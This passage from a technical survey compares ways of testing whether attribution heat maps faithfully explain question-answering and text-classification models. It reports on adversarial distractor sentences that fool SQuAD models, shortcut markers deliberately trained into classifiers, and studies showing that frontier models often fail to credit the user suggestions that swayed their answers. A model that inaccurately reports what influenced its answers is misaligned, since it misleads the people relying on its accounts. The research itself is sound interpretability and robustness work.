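On 1,000 questions from the development set, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. The researchers studied four of these models most closely. When one of the four switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer used words from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 percent, but much of the drop comes from keeping the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, people scored 89.2 percent, while the four models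 scored between 39.0 and 46.9 percent.

Later models do better but still lose accuracy. The RoBERTa model that Ye and colleagues trained on SQuAD had an F1 of 92.2 percent on ordinary questions and 68.0 percent on adversarial ones. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, lost 14 points of F1 on questions that require several facts when the passage included four misleading paragraphs.

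The added sentences are useful for testing attribution because they fool a model on some questions and not on others. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" has failed to distinguish Champ Bowl XXXIV from Super Bowl XXXIII. If its answer did not depend on "Super" and "XXXIII" even before the attack, a faithful heat map of the original question should have shown this.

A model can also resist an attack for the wrong reason. When Jia and Liang retrained a model on passages with such sentences, its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4 percent. But F1 was only 39.2 percent when they put the added sentence at the front of the passage and used new fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. Its heat maps could correctly show that it ignored "Super", but anyone who used them to predict the outcome of the original attack would be wrong.

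### Question words and successful attacks

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used heat maps to predict which of these attacks succeed. They scored the question's words with integrated gradients, using an empty question with the passage unchanged as the reference input. Their model had an F1 of 84.6 percent on SQuAD, among the best at the time.

They first inspected 100 attacked examples. Attacks tended to work when the added sentence changed a word that the model had largely ignored. For instance, "Super" had a low attribution score in a question about Super Bowl XXIV, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the model. Attacks tended to fail when the added sentence lacked a word with a high score. "Australia" had a high score in a question about how Victoria ranks in Australia, and a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand had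 no effect.

The researchers then took 1,000 pairs, each with an added sentence and a question that the model had originally answered correctly. The added sentence caused the model to answer incorrectly in 508 cases. The attacks failed in 63 percent of cases where the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and in 40 percent of all other cases.

These figures imply that a high-scoring word was missing in about 400 cases. Predicting failure in those cases and success in the rest would have been right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always predicting success. The heat maps therefore carried only a little information about the attacks.

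Even this may overstate what the attributions contributed. An added sentence that lacks a high-scoring word will usually share fewer words with the question, and that alone could make it less distracting. Jia and Liang found that models resisted added sentences more often when the question was short, and explained that changing one word of a short question leaves little overlap. The missing control is a comparison with sentences that lack the same number of low-scoring nouns.

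Mudrakarta and colleagues also show five failed attacks that succeeded once the team put the high-scoring words back. The sentence about Adelaide worked after they replaced "New Zealand" with "Australia". But in three of the five attacks, including this one, they also moved the sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning, so the new position may be why those attacks succeeded.

Their experiment on questions about images has a better control. They put phrases without content before each question, some made of words that often had high attribution scores and some of words that did not. With "in not a lot of words" and two similar phrases, the model's accuracy fell from 61.1 percent to between 31.7 and 35.5 percent. With "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me", it fell only to between 49.8 and 55.7 percent. A human reader would ignore all six phrases, so the gap is good evidence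 that integrated gradients had found words that affected the model's answers, though for a different task and model.

### Predicting behaviour from one heat map

Ye and colleagues developed this idea into a general test that can compare attribution methods. It has five steps:

1. State a hypothesis about how the model handles a question.
2. Make a small set of realistic edits that would reveal whether the hypothesis is true.
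3. Run the model on the edits and record a behavioural label z, which is 1 if the hypothesis held and 0 if it did not.
4. Reduce the heat map of the original example to a single factor f, usually the total score of the words that should matter if the hypothesis is true.
5. Predict z = 1 if f is above a threshold, and count how often the prediction is right.

For adversarial SQuAD, the hypothesis is that the added sentences don't change the model's answer, and z is 1 if the answer stays the same with each of them. The researchers kept only questions with more than three valid added sentences, which left 276 sets totaling 1,506 examples. The factor f is the total score of the proper nouns and numbers in the question. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that uses all of them should not change its answer because of a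 sentence about something else.

Two further experiments use HotpotQA. In the first, the model must say whether two things share a property, such as whether two astronauts are both from Germany. The researchers varied the property words in the passage, such as "French" and "German", to get all four combinations. If the model's answer changed at least once, they set z to 1, concluding that the model compares the properties. The factor is the total score of the property words. There were 50 sets, with 200 examples in total, including the set for the earlier question about two documentaries.

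The other HotpotQA experiment uses questions that chain two facts, such as what a footballer's father was voted to be in 1992. The researchers wrote sentences that answer only the main part of the question, such as one stating what another player was voted to be that year. Here f is the share of the question's total score that falls on its main part, and a high f predicts that the model will be fooled. The experiment had 50 sets with 150 examples.

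The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. DiffMask learns which words it can mask without changing the model's distribution over answers. The last three methods score pairs of words.

| Basis of the prediction | Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA, yes or no | HotpotQA, chained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 52.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Model's confidence | 58.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
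| DiffMask | 57.6 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| SHAP | 65.9 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| LIME | 67.7 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 58.6 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 69.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 70.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 |

On SQuAD, LIME and SHAP predicted the model's behaviour better than its confidence did, so their heat maps contain information that the output probability does not. Both methods calculate their scores from texts with masked words, which are unfamiliar to the model, but this evidently does not make the scores worthless. Even the best method, however, was wrong on three sets in ten.

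### Scores for pairs of words

Heat maps cannot express links between words, such as a comparison of the two occurrences of "documentary". Pairwise attribution can, because it gives a score to each pair of words. Attention attribution, an existing method of this kind, applies integrated gradients to the attention weights:

score(A) = A · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

Here A is the matrix of attention weights, F is the model's output, and α scales the weights from zero to their actual values. Summing the results over all heads and layers gives a score sᵢⱼ for the link between words i and j.

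Ye and colleagues object that this scales the weights in all layers at once. The weights in a higher layer normally depend on the output of the lower layers, so scaling them all together may distort the gradients. Their layer-wise version scales the weights in one layer and lets the model compute the others as usual. This raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 66 to 84 percent but made almost no difference on SQuAD.

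Links between pairs of phrases can reveal that a model is using a shortcut. For a question about which government position a certain woman held, the strongest link was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador". The model seemed to ignore the part of the question that identified the woman. When the researchers added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model answered with Clinton's position.

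The table supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that pairwise scores suit question answering better than token scores. Their own method came first in all three experiments, but Archipelago, which also scores pairs, did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in all three. On yes-or-no questions, the original attention attribution also did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

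The test also makes little use of how words are paired. For a set P of relevant words, the factor sums sᵢⱼ over every pair with at least one word in P, which is very close to a token score for the words in P. The layer-wise method's lead therefore suggests that it measures importance better, not that its pair format is more informative. Counting only the links between the two property words would test more directly whether pairs help.

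### How much the accuracies depend on the set-up

Ye and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the same sets they used for testing. This inflates every method's accuracy. If half of the labels are 1, a factor unrelated to the model's behaviour would still average about 58 percent accuracy on 50 sets and about 54 percent on 276.

The model's confidence on yes-or-no questions shows how misleading accuracy can be. Its accuracy is 64 percent, 12 points above always choosing the more common label. But the paper also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen set with z = 1 has a higher factor than one with z = 0, so 50 percent means no information. For confidence, it was 49.8 percent. The better attribution methods have AUCs above 50 percent. On yes-or-no questions, the layer-wise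 method reached 87.9 percent and integrated gradients 75.2. On SQuAD, the layer-wise method reached 72.1 percent, and LIME and SHAP both reached 68.3.

The HotpotQA samples are small. The scores of 84 and 72 percent correspond to 42 and 36 correct predictions, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. The gap between 78 and 76 percent on chained facts is one question.

A more basic difficulty is that the link from scores to behaviour is hand-made, so a wrong prediction can be the fault of the factor rather than the heat map. DiffMask gives high scores to many words, so their sum is not very informative, and the researchers accept that another formula might extract more information from the scores. A model might also rely heavily on "Super" and still treat "Champ" as close enough, since AddSent picks replacement names with similar vectors. The heat map would then be faithful,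 but the rule would wrongly predict that the model resists the attack.

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained a classifier on 500 examples to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Its inputs included LIME or SHAP scores summed by part of speech, separately for the question and the passage. They tested it on other examples, which avoids the threshold problem, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The control classifier received the same text properties and model probabilities, but no attributions.

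| Basis of the prediction | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 62.6 | 67.0 | 63.1 |
| Classifier without attributions | 63.6 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| Classifier with SHAP | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.3 |
| Classifier with LIME | 70.3 | 72.0 | 65.7 |

Attributions added almost 7 points on adversarial SQuAD but no more than 1 point on the other datasets. They may help mainly when the errors share a single cause.

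The attributions in this experiment come from the attacked passage itself, so the classifier detects errors rather than predicting what an edit will do. It can detect errors even from unfaithful heat maps. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong, would get a perfect score.

Some behaviour escapes token scores altogether. When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs in HotpotQA passages, the model often gave a different answer. They suspect that it had learned to favour certain positions, because the answer tends to be in the first paragraph, and they note that current attribution methods cannot indicate this. A heat map can show that "1932" mattered, but it has no way to show that "1932" mattered because it came first. (Researchers can also train such a habit into a model on purpose.)

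### Edits written by a language model

Writing edits by hand is slow, so the HotpotQA experiments had only 50 sets each. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh automated the work for text classification with editor models, which fill the gaps left by removing the highest-ranked words. To train an editor, they masked between 5 and 50 percent of each training text at random, added the text's label, and trained the model to restore the full text. During the test, the editor receives the target label instead of the text's own label.

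In this study, each word's contrastive attribution is its score for the model's first choice minus its score for the second. On the bridge question, "When" would get zero, as it did in the attribution for the probability of "1932".

The researchers check that the edited texts are natural by comparing their probability with that of the originals, but this measures only fluency. An edited review could read smoothly and still not express the target label.

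The table gives the average percentage of words that the editor had to replace before the model changed its label, so lower is better. Texts on which the label never changed count as 50%. The editor is Pythia 1.4B. Both datasets consist of film reviews (single sentences in SST-2, whole reviews in IMDB).

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned Gemma | IMDB, fine-tuned Gemma | SST-2, instruction-tuned Gemma | IMDB, instruction-tuned Gemma |
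|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

Ranking tokens by gradient size worked best on the fine-tuned model. The editor changed 67.5 percent of the labels on SST-2 with this ranking, compared with 22.5 percent with a random ranking. Integrated gradients and SHAP did no better than chance on this model. On the instruction-tuned model, every method was within about 4 points of the random ranking.

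Integrated gradients may have done worse because the researchers approximated it crudely, using only five steps, compared with 20 in the experiments of Achtibat and colleagues. The test may also favour the size of the gradient, because it measures how sensitive the output is to a change in a word, which is the information needed to choose edits.

Language models can already write similar edits for question answering. *COFFEQA* (2026) provides prompts for rewriting a passage as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. These edits are meant to produce training data, but they could also serve as a test. If "1941" replaces "1932" in the bridge passage and the model still answers "1932", it is probably answering from memory.

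However, this edit would not distinguish good heat maps from poor ones, because the string-matching program highlights "1932" and so predicts the change as well as any attribution method. To test the rest of the evidence, the editor would have to keep both years and change what the passage says about them, as in the version with "designed".

Automatic edits are also less natural than they seem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises tests that insert random words, because the results can be incoherent, and tests that change one concept at a time, because concepts often go together. "The bridge was repainted in 1932 and opened in 1975" is grammatical but implausible, because it has the bridge being repainted before it opened. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that synthetic texts may contain hidden patterns that language models can exploit. A sensible control would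 be to have the editor reword the passage without changing any relevant fact. If the answer still changes, the edits do not isolate the effect of changing a fact.

### Explanations in words

Researchers have also applied this kind of test to explanations in ordinary language. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to write realistic edits and checks written explanations against them, including on medical exam questions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model, GPT-5-mini, replaces the factor and the threshold. It receives a description of the attributions for a model's original answer and predicts how that model will answer a changed question. The score is how much the explanation improves the judge's predictions.

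Among the attribution-based explanations, naming the most influential sentence helped the judge most, more than naming sentences and single words together. The sentence scores were not necessarily more faithful. If the model usually answers correctly, pointing out a sentence with the relevant facts could improve the judge's predictions whether or not the model relied on that sentence.

Researchers can also ask a model what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models questions together with a user's suggested answer and asked them to name any information their answer depended on. To test whether the suggestion had influenced the answer, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four runs without it.

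Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and on non-influential suggestions. Guessing scores 0.50. A rule that labels a suggestion influential whenever the answer agrees with it scored between 0.76 and 0.89 without using any knowledge of the model. The rule succeeded mostly on wrong suggestions, which models rarely adopt unless influenced by them. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule does no better than chance, so testing whether a model can identify what it relied on requires those cases.

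The four extra runs would also be a useful precaution for edits to passages. A generative model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and an experimenter who ran each version only once could mistake that variation for an effect of the edit.

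## Models and inputs whose dependence is known

The tests so far use models whose inner workings nobody knows. An experimenter can also create a known dependence through the training data, the weights or the input, and then check whether a heat map shows it. This is the nearest thing to real ground truth, although the experimenter usually knows only part of what the output depends on. Adversarial sentences and distractor passages also let the experimenter control the input, but not what the model uses.

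### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained text classifiers to rely on marker tokens, #0 and #1, which occurred nowhere in the original data. To make an altered example, they copied a text, inserted markers at random positions and set the label as the markers prescribed, whatever the text said. They added these examples to the original data, which grew by 20 percent, so the model still had to learn the real task. They used three kinds of shortcut:

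- **One marker:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Marker in context:** #0 or #1 counts only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are present, and the one that comes earlier gives the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary examples also contained just one of the two tokens, with their labels unchanged, so that one token alone did not reliably indicate the label.

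They then checked that the models relied on the markers. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the models were at least 99.7 percent accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of image classifiers, makes a weaker argument because it relies on accuracy alone. It infers from an accuracy of about 99 percent that its models use the shapes in the pictures and not the backgrounds.

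The checks are convincing for one marker but incomplete for the marker in context. Every test text contains the context token, so a model that ignored it and always followed #0 or #1 would also get every text right. The stray markers in the training data make this less likely, but ruling it out would require testing the model on texts that contain a marker without the context token.

Bastings and colleagues scored each attribution method by precision, the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The table gives the results for film reviews of roughly 200 tokens, not much longer than a typical SQuAD passage. The gradient for a token is a vector, and the table includes results for two ways of reducing it to one number, taking its length or taking the mean of its components.

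| Method | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one marker | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
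| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The length of the gradient was by far the best choice for BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input found all of the single markers on the LSTM but little more than half of them on BERT. For integrated gradients, the choice of reference input mattered as much as the choice of method. The figures for BERT use a reference input of mask tokens. When padding tokens were used instead, precision on single markers fell from 0.99 to 0.28. Averaging over 1,000 steps instead of 100 made almost no difference.

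Each model was trained only once, so small differences in these results could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large reversals between BERT and the LSTM, which support evaluating a method separately for each kind of model.

### A version for question answering

These tasks have two labels, but a span predictor chooses among many positions. A version for SQuAD would need a marker that determines which span is right. In the bridge example, the experimenter could insert #0 or #1 into the passage at random and label the first date as the answer for #0 and the last date for #1. With #1, the answer to "When did the bridge open?" would be "1975".

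The same two checks apply here. A model trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered questions should follow the marker almost every time. An ordinary SQuAD model, which answers "1932" regardless of the marker, should match a randomly chosen marker about half the time. The experimenter would leave the answer's words out of the ranking and check whether the marker ranks first among the rest, so that the string-matching program doesn't score well. It would also make sense to explain the difference between the two dates' start logits, because the marker determines which date the model chooses. The model still has to recognise "1932" and "1975" as dates, and the design doesn't establish how much credit to give the words that help it do so.

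In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) turned SQuAD 2.0 into a classification task in which the model only has to decide whether the passage answers the question. The ground truth for the explanations is the sentence that contains the answer. They argue that a successful model must rely on this sentence, because the passage doesn't answer the question without it.

The paper's own check shows that this is often untrue. One of its two models almost always gives a probability of 0 or 1 that a question is answerable. Removing the sentence containing the answer lowered that probability by 0.62 on average, so the model still judged about 38 percent of the questions answerable without it. It may have chosen another plausible phrase, in which case a faithful heat map need not rank the answer's sentence first. The benchmark would be sounder if it kept only the questions where removing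 that sentence changes the model's decision.

With the second model, a span predictor, plain gradients ranked the right sentence first for 91 percent of the questions, integrated gradients for 86 percent, LIME for 70, SHAP for 66 and a random ranking for 25. LIME and SHAP may have scored lower because they had only 100 altered copies of each passage to learn from, against a default of 5,000. The task is also coarse, since the passages average about five sentences and a program that finds the sentence with the predicted answer would do very well.

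### SQuAD models that rely on position

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) built a dependence into real span predictors without adding any tokens. The models were trained only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage, then tested on the full development set. The table gives F1 in percent. BiDAF is an older LSTM-based reader.

| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
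|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answers in the first sentence only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

The random sample rules out the smaller amount of training data as the main cause. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages restored most of the performance, so the questions were not the cause either. The BERT model trained on first-sentence answers had learned to rely on the answer's position. It scored 85.81 percent when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 percent when it was elsewhere.

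As with the reordered HotpotQA paragraphs, a heat map cannot show this dependence on position. It has one score per token, and position is a property of every token, so position has no score of its own.

For BERT, one could try to split the number. The model's input vector for a token is the sum of a word embedding wᵢ, a position embedding pᵢ and a vector that marks the text segment. Gradient times input is linear in this vector, so the score divides into parts:

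xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + pᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + (segment part)

The position terms would form a second heat map. An experiment could test whether this map exposes the bias, and Ko and colleagues' models would suit this test because their bias is known. The split is not possible for XLNet, which represents only the distances between tokens.

Even here, the experimenter knows only part of what the model depends on. The biased BERT still has to pick the right words within the first sentence, which it does well, and the experimenter can't tell how from the training set-up. The bias also isn't typical of ordinary SQuAD models. BERT trained on all the questions scored about the same on those answered in the first sentence (88.68 percent) as on the others (88.61 percent).

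### Networks built by hand

Researchers who set a model's weights by hand know what it computes. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four small networks this way to solve puzzles on strings of symbols. The simplest decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Its memory holds one number, which rises by a fixed amount for each a and falls by the same amount for each b. A correct heat map should therefore give a's and b's scores of opposite sign and similar size.

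Gradient times input and integrated gradients produced this pattern. The plain gradient gave every symbol a score of zero because Hao summed the components of each gradient vector, and they cancelled out. Cancellation may also explain why the mean of the gradient did so badly on the planted markers.

Two of the networks perform the same harder task of detecting whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, with or without other symbols in between. In "acb", the a and the b form such a pair and the c is irrelevant. One network counts symbols and completed pairs. The other tracks which of a few possible states it is in and overwrites its memory at every step. They classify every string identically, but their heat maps differ. On the counting network, occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients highlighted both the a and the b. On the state-tracking network, the plain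 gradient, gradient times input and LRP highlighted only the last symbol.

Hao also ran a deletion test, repeatedly removing the top-ranked symbol and recomputing the scores until no pair remained. A shortened string is still a valid string, so the out-of-distribution objection does not apply. The test removes 42.7 percent of the symbols on average with the best possible ranking and 96.1 percent with a random one. With integrated gradients, it removed 47.5 percent on the counting network but 94.9 percent on the state-tracking network. With occlusion, it removed 61.8 percent on the counting network and 52.6 percent on the state-tracking network.

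Some departures from the expected heat map are not clearly failures. On the counting network, LRP credited the b in "acb" but not the a because, as Hao explains, only the b raises the counter that determines the output. LRP's attribution therefore reflects the mechanism, while Hao's standard is based on the function, under which removing either symbol destroys the pair. Even with all the weights known, it remains unclear which of these an attribution should report.

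Hao also pushed the networks' internal switches almost fully open or shut, which is more extreme than in trained networks and drives gradients towards zero. On a fourth network, which matches brackets, all three gradient-based methods returned nothing. In a separate test on the a's-and-b's network, LRP left stretches with equal numbers of a's and b's blank in 99.8 percent of strings at the most extreme setting, but in only 6.5 percent at a milder setting where the network was still 99.8 percent accurate.

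### Verbs that agree with their subjects

Subject-verb agreement is a known dependence in ordinary text. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 29,000 such examples from natural sentences. They applied attribution methods to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms and checked whether the subject was among the two top-ranked tokens. ALTI-Logit, in the table below, traces the logit back through the attention layers but not through the feed-forward layers.

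| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient, size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient size does well on BERT, as it did with planted markers, but barely beats chance on Llama. Following the advice Bastings and colleagues give for BERT would therefore have led to a poor choice of method for a current generative model. AttnLRP leads clearly on Llama but comes third on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues cannot explain this change in ranking, since the models consist of similar parts.

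The ground truth here is weaker than a verified shortcut. The researchers used a parser to identify the subject and kept only the examples that the model got right, but they did not check that the model had used the subject. In "These keys are", the model could take the number from "These". Changing "keys" to "key" in sentences without such a clue, and seeing whether the model's preferred verb form changes, would test this. Labelling errors can also change the scores. An earlier benchmark took the first subject in the sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 (the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank) was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

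### From planted cues to ordinary questions

A planted marker is rare, decisive and unrelated to the rest of the text. To answer an ordinary SQuAD question, a model probably combines several common words, none of them decisive alone. On film reviews, adding a single context token to the shortcut cut the precision of gradient times input on the LSTM from 1.00 to 0.35. A method's success with one marker is therefore poor evidence that it will find the link between "opened" and "1932".

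A program could also find the markers without using the model, by highlighting the strangest token in the text. To guard against this, the experimenter can apply the attribution method to the same text with both the model that learned the shortcut and the model trained on the original data. A faithful method should rank the marker high for the first model and much lower for the second.

Failure is more informative than success. If a method misses a token that decides the output by itself, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence in the same kind of model. But the model with the shortcut, like the retrained models in ROAR, is not the one people want explained.

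Known dependence can also be used to check the faithfulness tests themselves. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that a faithfulness score near zero can mean either that the attributions are wrong or that the test cannot detect faithfulness. To tell which, it takes sentences with exactly one positive or negative word, deletes that word, and checks whether the test detects the expected change. On SQuAD, one could run a deletion test on a model with a planted marker. If a ranking with the marker on top scored no better than a random one, the test would be at fault.

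Using invented facts would also prevent the model from answering from memory. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned language models on fictitious knowledge so that they knew which training documents each fact came from. They traced answers to training documents rather than to input words, but in a test of heat maps, a passage about a bridge that never existed would likewise make the source of the answer known. Repeated documents and distracting wording consistently made attribution worse in their benchmark, so a test with only one source per fact and no distracting wording would probably overstate how well the methods work.

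### Influence established by withholding information

Researchers can also establish a dependence for each answer without changing the model. Zhou and colleagues did this with four extra runs that left out the user's suggestion, and such runs work equally well for a retrieved passage or any other piece of information that points to a known answer. A piece is labeled influential if the model gives that answer with the piece and in at most one of the four runs without it. It is non-influential if the model does not give that answer with the piece, or gives it in at least three of the runs without it. It is unscored if the model gives that answer with the piece and in exactly two of the runs without it.

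A model makes an omission error if it fails to credit an influential piece, and a false attribution if it credits a non-influential one. Nine of the eleven frontier models credited influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions, but also 65 percent of those that made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55 and 23 percent, respectively. Fine-tuning on corrected statements raised the balanced accuracy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86.

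These figures are for sentences that models write about themselves, not for token scores. The labels could still be used to test heat maps, by adding up the scores of the tokens in the suggestion and checking whether the total is higher when the suggestion was influential. The comparison should include only answers that agree with the suggestion. The string-matching program would then fail the test, because it highlights the suggested answer whether or not the suggestion was influential.

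Occluding the whole suggestion measures nearly the same thing as the label, so this method would have a built-in advantage in the test. The label "non-influential" is also limited, because it means only that the answer stayed the same. A model that can give the bridge's opening date, 1932, without the suggestion may still copy the date from the suggestion when it is present. A high score for the suggestion would then be faithful but would count as an error.

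The labels also apply to a whole piece of information. If the piece is a SQuAD passage, they show whether the passage mattered but not whether the word "opened" did. To label single words, the experimenter would have to withhold single words, which would damage the text as the deletion tests do.

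## Whether the tests agree with one another

An attribution method that came first on every kind of test would be a strong candidate for use on SQuAD, because span masks, deletion tests and planted markers have different flaws. It is hard to tell whether such a method exists, since most studies run each test on a different model or dataset. Lan and colleagues, however, ran a span test and a deletion test on the same 350 answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, using Llama 3.1-8B for both.

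### Two tests on the same questions

Their own method is the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS). Each time the model is about to write a token, MACS looks at how strongly the current position attends to each token of the input. In every layer it takes the highest weight that any attention head gives to token i and mixes it with a constant:

mᵢ = 0.8 · (highest weight on token i) + 0.2

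It then multiplies these values across the layers. In a model with three layers, a token whose highest weight is 0.5 in each layer gets 0.6³ = 0.22. A token with 0.9 in the first layer and 0 in the other two gets 0.92 · 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04. The method therefore gives higher scores to tokens that receive steady attention across layers. Like other scores based on attention alone, these scores do not depend on which token the model writes next, so they cannot explain why the model wrote "1932" rather than "1975".

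Lan and colleagues scored the span test by the area under the precision-recall curve. For the deletion test, they blocked attention to between 1 and 20 percent of the passage, first from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and took the area between the two curves (the Symmetric Relevance Gain). They measured the effect on the model's logits, on perplexity and on the overlap between the new and original responses (ROUGE-L). The table gives 95 percent intervals. Lower is better for perplexity and higher is better for the rest.

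| Method | Answer span | Deletion, logits | Deletion, perplexity | Deletion, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 ± 0.033 | 0.084 ± 0.006 | −0.118 ± 0.013 | 0.315 ± 0.021 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 ± 0.030 | 0.090 ± 0.006 | −0.126 ± 0.013 | 0.323 ± 0.022 |
| AtMan | 0.315 ± 0.032 | 0.019 ± 0.006 | −0.021 ± 0.010 | 0.055 ± 0.020 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 ± 0.021 | 0.028 ± 0.005 | −0.039 ± 0.009 | 0.082 ± 0.019 |
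| Random scores | 0.113 ± 0.012 | −0.003 ± 0.003 | −0.003 ± 0.005 | −0.006 ± 0.011 |

(The paper prints the perplexity figure for random scores as −0.003 in one table and 0.003 in another.)

MACS leads on the answer span and AttnLRP leads on all three deletion measures, but the intervals do not support either lead. For two independent averages, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. On the span test this is √(0.033² + 0.030²) = 0.045, and MACS leads by 0.036. On perplexity the margin is 0.018, and AttnLRP leads by 0.008. Because every method ran on the same questions, comparing them question by question would probably give narrower margins, but the paper does not report that comparison. Both methods are well ahead of AtMan and rollout on both tests.

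The reversal between AtMan and rollout is better supported. AtMan scores far higher on the span test, but rollout does better on deletion. Rollout's lead on deletion is slightly larger than the margin for logits and perplexity, and slightly smaller than it for ROUGE-L. Two other overlap measures in the paper also favour rollout, but all five measures presumably come from the same altered runs, so they don't confirm the result independently.

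The two deletion curves explain this reversal. Blocking the tokens AtMan ranked highest raised perplexity by 4.6 percent on average, against 4.0 percent for rollout. Blocking the lowest-ranked tokens should have had little effect, but it raised perplexity by 2.5 percent for AtMan and only 0.2 percent for rollout. The other four measures follow the same pattern. AtMan is thus slightly better than rollout at finding the words that matter most, which is all a span test checks, but worse at finding those that matter least.

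It is also unclear which response Lan and colleagues use to calculate perplexity. They generate a new response after each deletion and describe the measure as the perplexity of the generated sequence. If they mean the new response, perplexity would barely change when a model switches confidently from "1932" to "1975", although the overlap measures would detect the switch.

### Choosing the best step with the answer in hand

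A generative model produces a new heat map for every token it writes. Lan and colleagues calculated the span score at each step and kept the highest one for each question. They reason that a method may highlight the answer most clearly at one step.

Using only the best step inflates the score, because identifying that step requires the answer span that the heat map is meant to reveal. Suppose that a model takes four steps to answer the bridge question and that one method ranks "1932" fifth, first, fourth and second. The average precision at these steps is 0.20, 1, 0.25 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.49. A second method ranks "1932" second at every step and has a mean of 0.50. If only the best step counts, the first method scores 1 and the second still scores 0.50. This scoring favors heat maps that vary from step to step, and someone who reads a heat map without knowing the answer cannot tell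 which step is best.

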